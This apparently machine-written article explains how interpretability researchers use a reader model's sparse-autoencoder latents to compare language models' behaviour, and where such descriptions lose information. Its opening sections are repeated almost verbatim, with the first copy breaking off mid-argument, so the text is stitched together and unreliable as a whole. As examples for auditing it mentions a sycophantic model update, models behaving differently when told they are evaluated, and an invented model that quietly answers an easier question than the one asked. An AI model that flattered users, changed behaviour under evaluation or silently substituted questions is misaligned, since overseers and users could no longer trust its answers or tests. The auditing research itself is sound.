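# Ontology mismatch when one AI model describes another model's behavior

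## Describing one model's behavior with another model's concepts

Companies revise their language models every few months, and each revision changes the models' answers in ways that nobody fully lists in advance. Suppose an analyst wants to know how a new model's answers differ from its predecessor's. She cannot see inside either model and has only their answers to the same 1,000 questions.

She could write tests, but they would catch only what she thought to look for. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) suggest that an open-ended comparison of the models' internals might have revealed, before release, that the April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o was "overly sycophantic". The analyst can't see her models' internals, but she can run all 2,000 answers through another model whose internal concepts researchers have already cataloged, and count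 which concepts turn up more often in one set of answers than in the other.

A reader model describes the behavior of a target model using a finite catalog of concepts, fixed before the target produced its answers. If the target's behavior depends on a distinction missing from the catalog, the description leaves that behavior out. An ontology is the set of distinctions a system draws, so this problem is called ontology mismatch.

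### Activations, latents and labels

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a long vector for every token, called the activation. The individual numbers in this vector rarely mean anything on their own. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) sets out two hypotheses behind the usual way of interpreting activations. The first is that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations. The second is that the space has room for more concepts than it has dimensions, because the directions only need to be almost perpendicular.

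A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that looks for such directions. For an activation $x$ it computes

$$a = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,a + b_{dec}.$$

The encoder, on the left, multiplies the activation $x$ by a learned matrix, adds a learned offset and applies a function $\sigma$ that, in the simplest version, turns negative results into zeros. Its output $a$ is much longer than $x$, and nearly all of its entries are zero. The decoder, on the right, rebuilds the activation from the few nonzero entries. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a direction, and $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its entry in $a$, plus an offset. An entry together with its direction is a latent, and the whole set of directions is the dictionary. A latent is active, or fires, on a token when its entry is above zero.

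Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make this quantity small, where $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i \|d_i\|.$$

The left term penalizes reconstruction errors, the right term penalizes activity, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between them. Neither term refers to human concepts, but researchers found that the tokens on which a latent fires tend to share a recognizable meaning.

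Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, and they call the resulting set of features incomplete. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents never fired over a sample of 10 million tokens.

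A latent starts out as an unnamed direction, so it needs a label. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a common method, which is to give a language model ten random phrases on which the latent fires and ten on which it does not, and ask for a short phrase that captures the difference, such as "mentions of dogs". This phrase becomes the latent's label. Twenty phrases are limited evidence for a label. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, treat any such description as a hypothesis. They ask that it at least predict whether the latent will fire on examples that were not used to write it.

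A description can use only the reader's vocabulary, which consists of its labeled latents and may be smaller than its full dictionary of latents. Jiang and colleagues used an SAE with 65,536 latents but found only 61,521 labels. They suggest this may be because Goodfire, the company behind the SAE, removed many of the features it considered harmful. If so, the missing labels may be ones that an analyst looking for harmful behavior needs.

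### The reading procedure

With a reader, a dictionary and a set of labels in hand, the comparison takes five steps.

1. Pass each answer through the reader and record the value of every latent on every token.
2. For each latent, keep the highest value it reaches anywhere in the answer.
3. Replace that value with 1 if it is above zero and with 0 if it is not. Each answer is now a long row of present-or-absent marks.
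4. For each latent, compute the share of answers marked 1 in the new set and in the old set, and subtract one share from the other.
5. Sort the latents by this difference and report the labels at the top.

Jiang and colleagues' data-analysis toolkit follows this procedure with some added filters. They keep at most 200 latents, drop any whose two shares differ by less than 3 percentage points, write new labels for the rest, and have a language model merge these labels into at most ten statements. An LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a text has a stated property, then checks every statement against every answer. The judge can remove false statements but can't add behaviors that are missing from the latents' labels. The 3-point cut-off also excludes a behavior that rises from 0% to 2% of answers, even if a latent tracks it well, and rare behaviors are often the ones a safety analyst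 cares about most.

Steps 2 and 3 discard a lot of information. A latent that fires on one token of a long answer gets the same mark as one that fires throughout. Longer answers also give every latent more chances to fire, so a new model that only writes longer answers will seem to show more of almost everything. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) gives a reason to be careful here.

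## Describing one model's behavior with another model's concepts

Companies revise their language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, every few months, and each revision changes the answers in ways that nobody fully lists in advance. Suppose an analyst wants to know how a new model's answers differ from those of the model it replaces. She cannot see inside either model and has only their answers to the same 1,000 questions.

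She could write tests, but they would only catch what she thought to test for. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, suggest that an open-ended comparison of the models' internals might have flagged the "overly sycophantic" April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o before release. The analyst has no internals to compare, but she can pass all 2,000 answers through another model whose internal concepts researchers have already cataloged, and compare how often each concept appears in the two sets.

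A reader model reads a target model's answers and describes the target's behavior using a finite catalog of concepts, which was fixed before the answers existed. If the behavior depends on a distinction missing from the catalog, the description leaves that behavior out. This is ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of distinctions a system draws.

### Activations, latents and labels

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. The individual numbers seldom mean anything on their own. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes two hypotheses behind the usual way of interpreting activations. The first is that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations. The second is that a model can represent more concepts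 than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular to one another.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that looks for such directions. For an activation $x$ it computes

$$a = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,a + b_{dec}.$$

The formula on the left is the encoder. It multiplies the activation $x$ by a learned matrix, adds a learned offset and applies a function $\sigma$ that, in the simplest version, turns negative results into zeros. The output $a$ is much longer than $x$, and nearly all of its entries are zero. The decoder, on the right, rebuilds the activation from the few nonzero entries. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a direction, and $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its entry in $a$, plus an offset. An entry together with its direction is a latent, and the set of directions is the dictionary. A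 latent is active on a token, or fires, when its entry is above zero.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the following quantity small, where $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i \|d_i\|.$$

The left term penalizes reconstruction errors, the right term penalizes activity, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Neither term refers to human concepts, but researchers found that the tokens on which a latent fires tend to share a recognizable meaning.

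Dictionaries of latents capture only part of a model's activations. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

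A latent starts as an unnamed direction, so someone has to label it. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a common method. They give a language model ten random phrases on which the latent fires and ten on which it does not, and ask for a short phrase that captures the difference, such as "mentions of dogs". That phrase becomes the latent's label, though twenty examples are limited evidence. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat any such label as a hypothesis. They count it as moderately supported only once it predicts whether the latent will fire on unseen examples.

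A description can draw only on the reader's vocabulary, which consists of its latents and their labels. The SAE that Jiang and colleagues used has 65,536 latents, but they found only 61,521 labels. They suggest this may be because Goodfire, the company behind the SAE, had removed many harmful features. If so, the gap is a problem for an analyst looking for harmful behavior.

### The reading procedure

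With a reader, a dictionary and a set of labels in hand, the comparison takes five steps.

1. Pass each answer through the reader and record the value of every latent on every token.
2. For each latent, keep the highest value it reaches anywhere in the answer.
3. Replace that value with 1 if it is above zero and with 0 if it is not. Each answer is now a long row of present-or-absent marks.
4. For each latent, compute the share of answers marked 1 in the new set and in the old set, and subtract the old share from the new.
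5. Sort the latents by the size of this difference and report the labels at the top.

Jiang and colleagues, whose data-analysis toolkit works this way, also filter the latents. They keep at most 200, drop any whose two shares differ by less than 3 percentage points, write new labels for the rest, and have a language model merge these into no more than ten statements. An LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a text has a stated property, then checks every statement against every answer. This check can remove false statements, but it cannot add any that did not come from a latent. The 3-point cutoff also excludes a behavior that goes from 0% to 2% of answers, even if a latent tracks it well, and rare behaviors are often the ones a safety analyst cares about most.

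Steps 2 and 3 discard a lot of information. A latent that fires on one token of a long answer gets the same mark as one that fires throughout. Longer answers also give every latent more chances to fire, so a new model that only writes longer answers may seem to show more of almost every concept. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), a study of how active latents change across languages, scripts and rewordings, reports a related problem. When its measure used the maximum over tokens, it saturated near 1.0 and no longer cleanly separated the test conditions from their baselines. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) hedge by computing four versions: present-or-absent, maximum, mean and sum.

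### Reading text and reading activations

The methods described so far need only the target's text. The activations and the SAE both come from the reader, so the target can be a closed commercial model that the analyst reaches through a website. The same reader can also be used for any number of targets. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, then read the game transcripts with Gemma 3 27B, a much smaller Google model, and a dictionary of about 262,000 latents. They did not need to examine the player model's internals. However, the activations in this kind of study are the reader's response to the text, and may not resemble what happened inside the target as it produced that text.

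The alternative is to read the target's own activations, and for that the analyst needs the target's weights, or at least a way to record its activations while it runs. She also needs a bridge, because two separately trained models do not share coordinates and their activations may not even have the same length. One such bridge is the crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced as an SAE that takes in several layers, or several models, at once. For models A and B processing the same text it computes

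$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^A_{enc}x^A + W^B_{enc}x^B + b_{enc}),$$

$$\hat{x}^A = W^A_{dec}f + b^A_{dec}, \qquad \hat{x}^B = W^B_{dec}f + b^B_{dec}.$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. Each latent has one value in $f$ but two directions, $d^A$ and $d^B$, one for each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken compare the directions' lengths with the ratio $\|d^A\| / (\|d^A\| + \|d^B\|)$, which is near 1 for a latent that only A uses, near 0 for one that only B uses, and about 0.5 for one that both models use. They trained crosscoders on 100 million pairs of activations from Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first had to match up the activations because the two models split text into tokens differently.

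### Four points of loss

Between the target and the finished description there are four points at which a behavior can drop out.

The reason for a target model's behavior may not appear in the text it produces. For example, a target might internally represent that a question comes from a test and answer more carefully as a result. If the answer doesn't mention tests, no reader can recover that reason from the text, but access to the target's activations might reveal it.

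The reader model may not represent a concept needed to describe the target model's behavior. Suppose the target mixes blunders into its chess advice, but the reader's training included so little chess that its activations don't distinguish blunders from sound moves. A dictionary trained on those activations can't capture the difference, even though it is present in the target's text.

A dictionary may have no latent for the behavior being described. Jiang and colleagues planted a few unusual texts in a collection, among them Croatian texts full of emojis, and looked for the patterns with two dictionaries for the same small reader model, Gemma 2 2B. They recovered none of the patterns with the dictionary of about 16,000 latents, probably because it often lacked the relevant ones. None of its labels contained "Croatian" or "Slavic", although a relevant latent could exist under another name.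 With the dictionary of about 65,000 latents, they recovered some patterns along with a lot of noise, so at least part of the failure came from the smaller dictionary rather than the reader.

The label may also be wrong. If a latent labeled "apologies" fires on any sentence that opens with "Unfortunately", two models that differ in how often they deliver bad news will appear to differ in how often they apologize.

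The dictionary can also lose a behavior only in part, when a latent covers some cases and misses others. One known cause is absorption, which can happen when one concept occurs only with a broader one, as "dog" occurs only with "animal". The training penalty is higher for two active latents than for one, so the SAE can reduce it by adding the "animal" direction to the "dog" latent and leaving the "animal" latent inactive on dogs. *A is for Absorption* (2024) demonstrates this in a toy model and proves that absorption lowers the training loss in such a hierarchy. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, gives the example of a latent for tokens that start with S, which may fire on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%.

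Absorption is probably not the only reason latents fail to fire. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) put compatible adjectives in front of nouns, turning "shovel" into "yellow shovel", and checked which latents fired on the noun. Typically, 20% to 60% of the latents that had fired on the bare noun no longer did, and dictionaries designed to reduce absorption showed much the same trend. This matters a little less for the reading procedure, because a latent that stops firing on the noun may still fire elsewhere in the answer.

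Even a latent with a good label may not fire reliably. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts similar to those on which a latent fires, then checked whether it fired again. Most latents did well. But of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poorly matched texts don't explain these failures, since human raters found 79% of the texts that failed to trigger a latent indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for genuine examples. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew wider, so a bigger dictionary, the obvious fix for a missing latent, has less reliable latents on average.

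### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The analyst from the beginning has her two sets of 1,000 answers, and the reader has a latent for clarifying questions. It fires in 38% of the new model's answers and 18% of the old model's, a difference of 20 points. The resulting description, that the new model asks more clarifying questions, is correct.

The new model has also developed a worse habit. When a question is hard, it answers an easier one without mentioning the switch. This happens in 40% of its answers and 5% of the old model's, the largest change between the two. No latent represents this habit, and none happens to fire more often when it occurs, so the procedure does not detect the difference.

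A little algebra covers both cases. Let $p$ be the share of answers that show a behavior, $s$ the share of those answers on which a given latent fires, and $q$ the share of the other answers on which it fires anyway. The procedure then marks a share $sp + q(1-p)$ of the answers, and if $s$ and $q$ are the same for both models, the difference it measures is

$$(s - q)(p_{new} - p_{old}).$$

For the clarifying questions, $s$ is 1 and $q$ is 0, so the measured difference equals the true difference. For the switched questions, $s$ equals $q$ for every latent in the dictionary, so the product is zero whatever the new model does. The table adds two cases in which some latent responds to only part of the habit.

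| Invented case | Answers with the behavior, old and new | Answers where a latent responds to it, old and new | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | 180 and 380 | 180 and 380 | +20 points |
| Switched questions, no latent | 50 and 400 | none | none |
| Switched questions, latent catches half | 50 and 400 | 25 and 200 | +17.5 points |
| Switched questions equally common, latent catches 90% of the old model's cases and 40% of the new model's | 400 and 400 | 360 and 160 | −20 points |

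In the last row, the description shows a drop even though the two models behave alike. This can happen when the new model expresses the same behavior in wording that the latent does not detect.

The analyst sees only the right-hand column, so she can't distinguish a behavior that never occurs from one that has no latent. The description's omission of switched questions is therefore not evidence that the new model answers what its users asked. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly conclude that an inactive latent does not show that the information is absent. To give the omission any weight, the analyst would have to collect answers that she knows contain the switch and check whether any latent fires more often on them than on the rest.

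## What a reader model finds in other models' outputs

An analyst can tell what a description has missed only if she already knows what it should contain. Jiang and colleagues, who released their toolkit in December 2025 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, therefore first tested each method on text whose properties they knew. Their reader was Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. Goodfire had trained its dictionary of 65,536 latents on layer 50, using a million chatbot conversations, and this chat data influenced several of the results.

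### Differences known in advance

The first test used film descriptions from IMDb, sorted by genre. For each genre, Jiang and colleagues compared its descriptions with 500 random ones from outside it. For the second test, one model answered the same questions in 13 different tones, and they compared the answers in each tone with the model's ordinary answers. GPT-5 then compared the true genre or tone with the labels of the five latents that differed most. It gave 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. The average was 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones.

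Those scores are less impressive when compared with a simpler method. Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-5 both sets of text and asked for the main difference in one sentence, and its answers scored 0.90 on genres and 0.78 on tones.

Some of the lost points come from the names of the tones. For the "organized" tone, the top latent's label was about transitions between questions and answers in educational content, which earned half a point. But the instruction for this tone told the model to write its answers as a list of questions and answers, so the label arguably described the text better than "organized" did. For the "imaginative" tone, the top label was about groups of people gathering to share stories, which was more clearly a mismatch.

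Both tests are easy in one respect, because each comparison has a single large difference that appears in nearly every text on one side. Two commercial models differ in many ways at once, and these differences mostly appear in a minority of their answers.

The planted texts mentioned earlier, such as Croatian with emojis or baseball rules with slang, were a harder test. Jiang and colleagues hid ten of them among 990 texts from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, papers and code. They looked for pairs of latents that occur together far more often than chance but have largely unrelated labels. With the Llama dictionary, they recovered all the planted combinations. Gemini 2.5 Flash was inconsistent at the same task. In a larger collection with 1% planted texts, it reported the baseball combination in all ten batches of 1,000 texts and the Croatian one in a single batch.

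However, the experimenters knew what they were looking for. They picked the relevant pairs by keyword, and for the Croatian texts they accepted labels containing "russian" or "slavic". An analyst who didn't know the answer would have to notice such a pair among all the others and work out that it stood for Croatian.

### Ten frontier models and five generations

For the main comparison, ten frontier models from mid-2025 answered 1,000 chat prompts. Jiang and colleagues took three of them in turn as the target. For each latent, they subtracted the highest share among the other nine models from the target's share, so a latent counts as distinctive only if the target's share is higher than every other model's.

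xAI's Grok-4 stood out for how it handled ambiguity. One prompt described eggs going in and out of a carton, then asked how many had left "the basket". Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle had mentioned no basket, considered several readings, and invited the user to clarify. According to the LLM judge, it asked for more context 45.6 percentage points more often than the runner-up, GPT-5, and offered further help 46.3 points more often. A single closing sentence can do both, so the two figures probably count many of the same answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B used tables 38.1 points more often than its nearest rival, and Gemini 2.5 Pro opened by cheerfully agreeing to help 50.9 points more often.

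Two LLM baselines did the same job without a dictionary. In both, Gemini 2.5 Flash noted differences between the answers prompt by prompt, in its own words. One baseline then summarized these notes and the other clustered them. On average, the dictionary's statements described larger differences than the baselines' did. The judge also accepted more of them in the ten-model comparisons, but with only two sets of answers, it accepted about as many from each method. Jiang and colleagues offer the persuasive explanation that thousands of freely worded notes are hard to add up, whereas a latent is the same in every answer and can be counted.

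The differences between the lists matter more here. Both baselines detected that GPT-OSS-120B adds "TL;DR" summaries about 17 points more often than the next-highest model. The dictionary's verified statements do not include this, and the closest one, about giving a short answer first, has a difference of only 2.6 points. But the dictionary detected corrupted characters in the same model's answers, with a difference of 35.4 points, which neither baseline reported. When the target was LLaVA-Next, a model fine-tuned from Vicuna-7B to handle images, the summarizing baseline reported more flawed reasoning and more factual errors, neither of which was on the dictionary's list. The dictionary may be generally weak at detecting such errors, since correct and incorrect sums look similar as text.

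The dictionary's clearest advantage is cost. The table gives the tokens each method processed, in millions.

| Comparison | Reader and dictionary | LLM, summarizing | LLM, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model against nine others | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna-7B | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without a notice | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

The gap is widest with ten models because the reader processes each answer once and reuses the latents for every comparison, while the baselines have to start again for each one.

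For the last row, Gemini 2.5 Flash was told either that it was being evaluated or that it was running in production before it solved 2,000 programming problems. Compared with no notice, it stated the aim of the problem 23.4 points more often with the evaluation notice, and broke problems into steps 18.2 points more often with the production notice. Both notices made its answers more methodical, which may be an effect of any system prompt rather than awareness of being tested. There was no neutral notice to check this against.

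In a separate case study, Jiang and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. They kept only latents whose share rose at every step, which would exclude a behavior that peaked in GPT-4o and then declined, however strong it was. The remaining trends include more hyphenated technical terms, more list-like layouts, and more explanations that acknowledge trade-offs. Offers of personalized follow-up became common from GPT-4.1 onward.

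They also looked for pairs of latents, one in the prompt and one in the answer, that occurred together more often over successive model generations. They chose one of about 70 such pairs "largely out of interest". It suggested that newer models increasingly treat objects as living things when a user asks them to play a character. On 185 new role-play prompts, the judge confirmed the trend, and GPT-5 treated objects this way almost every time. The same search on the training data of Tulu 3, an open model, found math prompts whose answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tests on new prompts showed that the model had learned the phrase and sometimes used it for coding problems too. The method is most useful for findings like this, which few people would have thought to test for.

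### Where the vocabulary fails

A separate experiment on search shows the gaps in the vocabulary more directly, because each query tests one concept. Jiang and colleagues wrote 30 to 50 queries for each of six collections of 10,000 texts, describing a property rather than a topic. For each query they found latents with suitable labels and ranked the texts by how strongly those latents fired. An LLM judge decided which texts really had the property. If $R$ is the set of texts that do, and $d_k$ is the text in position $k$ of the ranking, the score is the average precision

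$$AP = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{k\,:\,d_k \in R} \frac{|\{d_i \in R : i \le k\}|}{k}.$$

A ranking's score is computed by taking, at each relevant text, the share of texts so far that were relevant, and averaging these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1. The comparison method has a language model write phrases that might appear in a matching text. It then uses an OpenAI model to turn the phrases and texts into vectors, and ranks the texts by their similarity to the phrases.

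| Property in the query | Label of the best-matching latent | Latents | Phrase search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning uses symmetry or conservation laws to simplify a problem | Physics conservation laws and their formal statements | 0.050 | 0.137 |
| Answer puts questions to the user | The assistant soliciting user opinion or input through questions | 0.159 | 0.499 |
| Text is sexually explicit | Sexually explicit erotic narrative passages | 0.063 | 0.436 |
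| Answer is stuck in a loop | Model is stuck in a repetitive output loop | 0.532 | 0.129 |

The last row shows one of the dictionary's successes. Phrase search favored texts that resembled its invented phrases, such as "Grass is green", while the latents found texts that were actually stuck in a loop. Across the six collections, the latents generally matched or beat the alternatives.

The failures have different causes. For symmetry, even the best label is about physics, so the dictionary seems to lack an entry for using symmetry as a shortcut in an argument. Phrase search also did badly on this query. For questions put to the user, the label fits almost perfectly but the ranking is poor, so the latent either misses many such questions or fires on a lot of other text.

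The low score for sexually explicit text may be related to missing labels. About 6% of the dictionary's latents (4,015) have no label, possibly because Goodfire removed harmful features. The search finds latents by their labels, so it misses unlabeled ones even if they fire on exactly the right text. One label for erotic narrative remains, so any such removal was incomplete. Nobody has tested whether the missing labels caused the low score, but an analyst who wants to know whether a new model writes more harmful text should not be reassured if this dictionary shows no increase.

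A latent that ranks texts badly can still reveal a large difference between models. Suppose a latent fires on half of the answers that question the user and on 10% of the rest. By the formula from the worked example, a true difference of 45 points shows up as 18, well above the toolkit's 3-point cutoff, while a true difference of 5 points shows up as 2 and is filtered out. This is probably why the same dictionary revealed Grok-4's requests for clarification but did so poorly on the query about questions.

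The vocabulary can also distort a description without leaving anything out. When Jiang and colleagues grouped 1,000 solutions to school math problems using only latents labeled as related to step-by-step reasoning, they got sensible groups, such as solutions that proceed by "first" and "then". But on tweets already labeled for sentiment or emotion, neither their groups nor those from ordinary embeddings matched the labels. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a dictionary might have many more latents for sadness than for surprise, and would then separate kinds of sadness before it separated sadness from surprise.

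### Reader size, dictionary width and training data

To see whether a better reader would solve these problems, Jiang and colleagues compared the 70B reader with Llama 3.1 8B, which has about a ninth as many parameters. As far as they know, Goodfire built both dictionaries with the same method, at the same size and from the same kind of chat data, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of reader size.

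They sampled 100 latents that were active in more than 10% of the texts, wrote new labels for them from the texts under study, and had a judge decide which texts fitted each label. They scored each latent by F1, which combines the share of texts activating the latent that fit its label with the share of texts fitting the label that activate the latent. The larger reader had a clearly higher median F1 on GPT-5's chat answers. The two readers scored about the same on biology abstracts and the Pile.

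With Goodfire's original labels instead, the 70B reader's scores were similar on all three collections. The 8B reader's scores were also stable, though more spread out. So the labels work tolerably well across collections, but a larger reader does not make latents much more accurate outside the kind of text that trained the dictionary. The experiment also doesn't test whether the 70B dictionary contains concepts that the 8B one lacks, which is the question that matters most for ontology mismatch. F1 evaluates only latents that exist, and this sample included only common ones.

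Dictionary width seems to matter more than reader size. Jiang and colleagues repeated the search experiment with Google's Gemma 2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters and dictionaries of about 16,000 to 131,000 latents. Scores improved with larger readers and with wider dictionaries, but the two readers performed about the same when both used dictionaries of 16,000 latents. Results on the planted texts also suggest that width matters. Only the wider of the two Gemma 2 2B dictionaries recovered any of the combinations, and the narrower one lacked labels such as "Croatian" altogether.

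On film genres and tones, the Gemma dictionary with 65,000 latents did notably worse than the Llama dictionary of the same width, so width is not the only factor. The two setups differ in model family, the reader's size and instruction tuning, the dictionary's training text and the source of the labels. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

The evidence on training data is the weakest of the three. The Llama dictionary did best on chat answers, reasoning traces and the Pile, which Jiang and colleagues point out resemble the conversations that trained it. Search improved on similar collections after they relabeled every latent using the Pile and chat data, but this shows an effect of the labeling text. They did not isolate the effect of the dictionary's own training text, which would require training two dictionaries for the same reader on different text.

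### What new labels can repair

Gemini 2.5 Flash writes the toolkit's new labels from the text under study. Relabeling helps when the old label fitted the original chat data but not the target's answers. The role-play finding depended on relabeling, because the supplier's label for that latent was "poetic descriptions of dynamic natural phenomena" and only the new label included giving agency to settings and objects.

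Relabeling a latent doesn't change which tokens it fires on, so a latent that catches half the cases of a behavior will still catch half. Relabeling could help with the 4,015 latents that have no labels, provided that Goodfire left the latents themselves in place. It can't help with a behavior that has no latent, or with a latent whose difference was too small to make the top 200.

The choice of examples can also introduce an error. For the OpenAI study, Jiang and colleagues used GPT-5 texts as the examples where a latent fired and GPT-3.5 Turbo texts as the examples where it did not. The two sets therefore also differ in every way the two models do, so a label may describe GPT-5's general style instead of what makes the latent fire. Taking both sets from a single model would avoid this.

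### Precision and recall

Two measures that people easily confuse help to sort out these results. Let $T$ be the set of real differences between two models and $D$ the set of differences in a description. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|T \cap D|}{|D|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|T \cap D|}{|T|}.$$

Precision is the share of a description's statements that are true, and recall is the share of the actual differences that the description includes. A list with nine true statements out of ten has a precision of 0.9, however many other differences it misses.

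An LLM judge checks the statements in $D$ one at a time, so it can estimate precision but not recall, which also depends on the differences in $T$ that $D$ omits. Jiang and colleagues come closer to measuring recall with coverage, the share of the target's answers for which at least one statement applies to that answer and to no rival's answer. But one broad statement can cover most answers even when $D$ omits ten narrower behaviors.

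A second problem with the judge is that it is also a reader. It has no fixed dictionary and applies its own standard for what counts as "nuanced" or "dismissive". The toolkit instructs it to answer no when unsure. If the reader finds a real pattern that the judge does not recognize, the judge rejects a true statement and recall falls. If the judge counts any polite offer of help as clarification, the reported percentages measure that broader category.

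In the toolkit, Gemini 2.5 Flash writes the new labels, merges them into statements and judges those statements. In the comparison with the evaluation notice, it also wrote the answers, so agreement among these steps is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models.

The toolkit's judge also checks the statements against the same answers used to generate them, so it can't detect when a difference arose by chance. If a latent fires in 20% of answers from both models and each gives 1,000 independent answers, a difference of 3 points or more will appear about one time in eleven. Using the same prompts for both models should make chance differences rarer, but any of the dictionary's 65,536 latents could show one.

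In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five methods in which a language model queries a target model and reports patterns in the target's behavior, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English. When they retested each reported pattern with 100 new queries, they estimated that between 40% and 95% of the patterns were false.

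Their remedy gives each pattern a score for the evidence in its favor, called an e-value, which averages at most 1 if the pattern is not real. With $K$ patterns tested and a tolerated false share $\alpha$, the method keeps the top $k$ patterns, where $k$ is the largest number for which the $k$-th highest e-value is at least $K/(\alpha k)$. The required e-value rises with the number of patterns tested. Reporting 200 of 65,536 latents with at most 10% false would require each to have an e-value of at least about 3,300.

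The filter reduced the share of false discoveries to around the 10% target, but it also removed 36% of the true discoveries on average. A refined version called DISCO recovered some of them by counting only the patterns it had tested. Madras and colleagues also ran a simulation with behaviors they had planted, so they could measure recall, the share of those behaviors that each method found. Recall was low for every method, partly because they had deliberately made the search hard. For real models, they report the number of true discoveries but not recall, because nobody can list all of a model's true behaviors.

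### Recall of behaviors planted on purpose

One way to know how many behaviors there are to find is to plant them. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite a hidden instruction to adopt one of 36 personas and compared its answers with those of the same model without the instruction. A language model, working without a dictionary, read about 20 pairs of answers on one theme and proposed a difference. Another then had to use this proposal to identify which model had written each new answer.

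For each persona, Pope and colleagues tried 35 themes unrelated to it, and they repeated everything four times. In every run, at least one theme led to a statement that named the persona, and on average 65% of the themes did. Nearly 99% of the themes produced a statement that passed the statistical test. So roughly a third of the themes led to a statement that was valid and useful for telling the models apart but didn't identify what the experimenters had changed. These statements usually described a related but vaguer trait.

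These figures probably overstate how well a reader model would do in harder cases. The 36 personas all show up clearly in open-ended text, only one was present at a time, and each was induced by a direct instruction, which changes behavior strongly.

In a test directly relevant to dictionaries, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026, *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*) compared the toolkit of Jiang and colleagues, with the same Llama reader, to an improved baseline that has a language model note differences, then clusters the notes and turns each cluster into a statement. They also fixed a flaw in the toolkit, which originally gave the reader only the answers, by including the prompt as well. The reader needs the prompt because "Yes, you should do it" means something different after a question about helping a friend than after a question about hurting one.

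One target was a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that had learned to give risky financial advice. Both methods reported harmful advice, but only the baseline reported that the altered model also wrote much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496. The other method missed this even though it has 65,536 concepts. A likely reason is that short answers make many latents fire less often, and each of these latents appears under its own label, with no label for length itself.

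The other target was a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned to assume its user is female. Neither method found this. Kempf and colleagues checked the answers and found that the model never stated the assumption in response to their 1,000 everyday prompts, only a few of which gave it an opportunity to. The information was lost at the first of the four points, before any reader was involved. Access to the model's activations might have helped. The section on dictionaries shared by several models describes planted behaviors that were recovered that way.

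Overall, they found the two methods about equally accurate. This need not contradict the earlier result in the dictionary's favor, because they compared models only in pairs, where the dictionary had shown little advantage. The methods differ more in the kind of statement they produce. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the baseline described the newer one as organizing information in tables, while the dictionary showed that it used more pipe and hyphen characters, which make up tables. A simple text search, with no judge involved, confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

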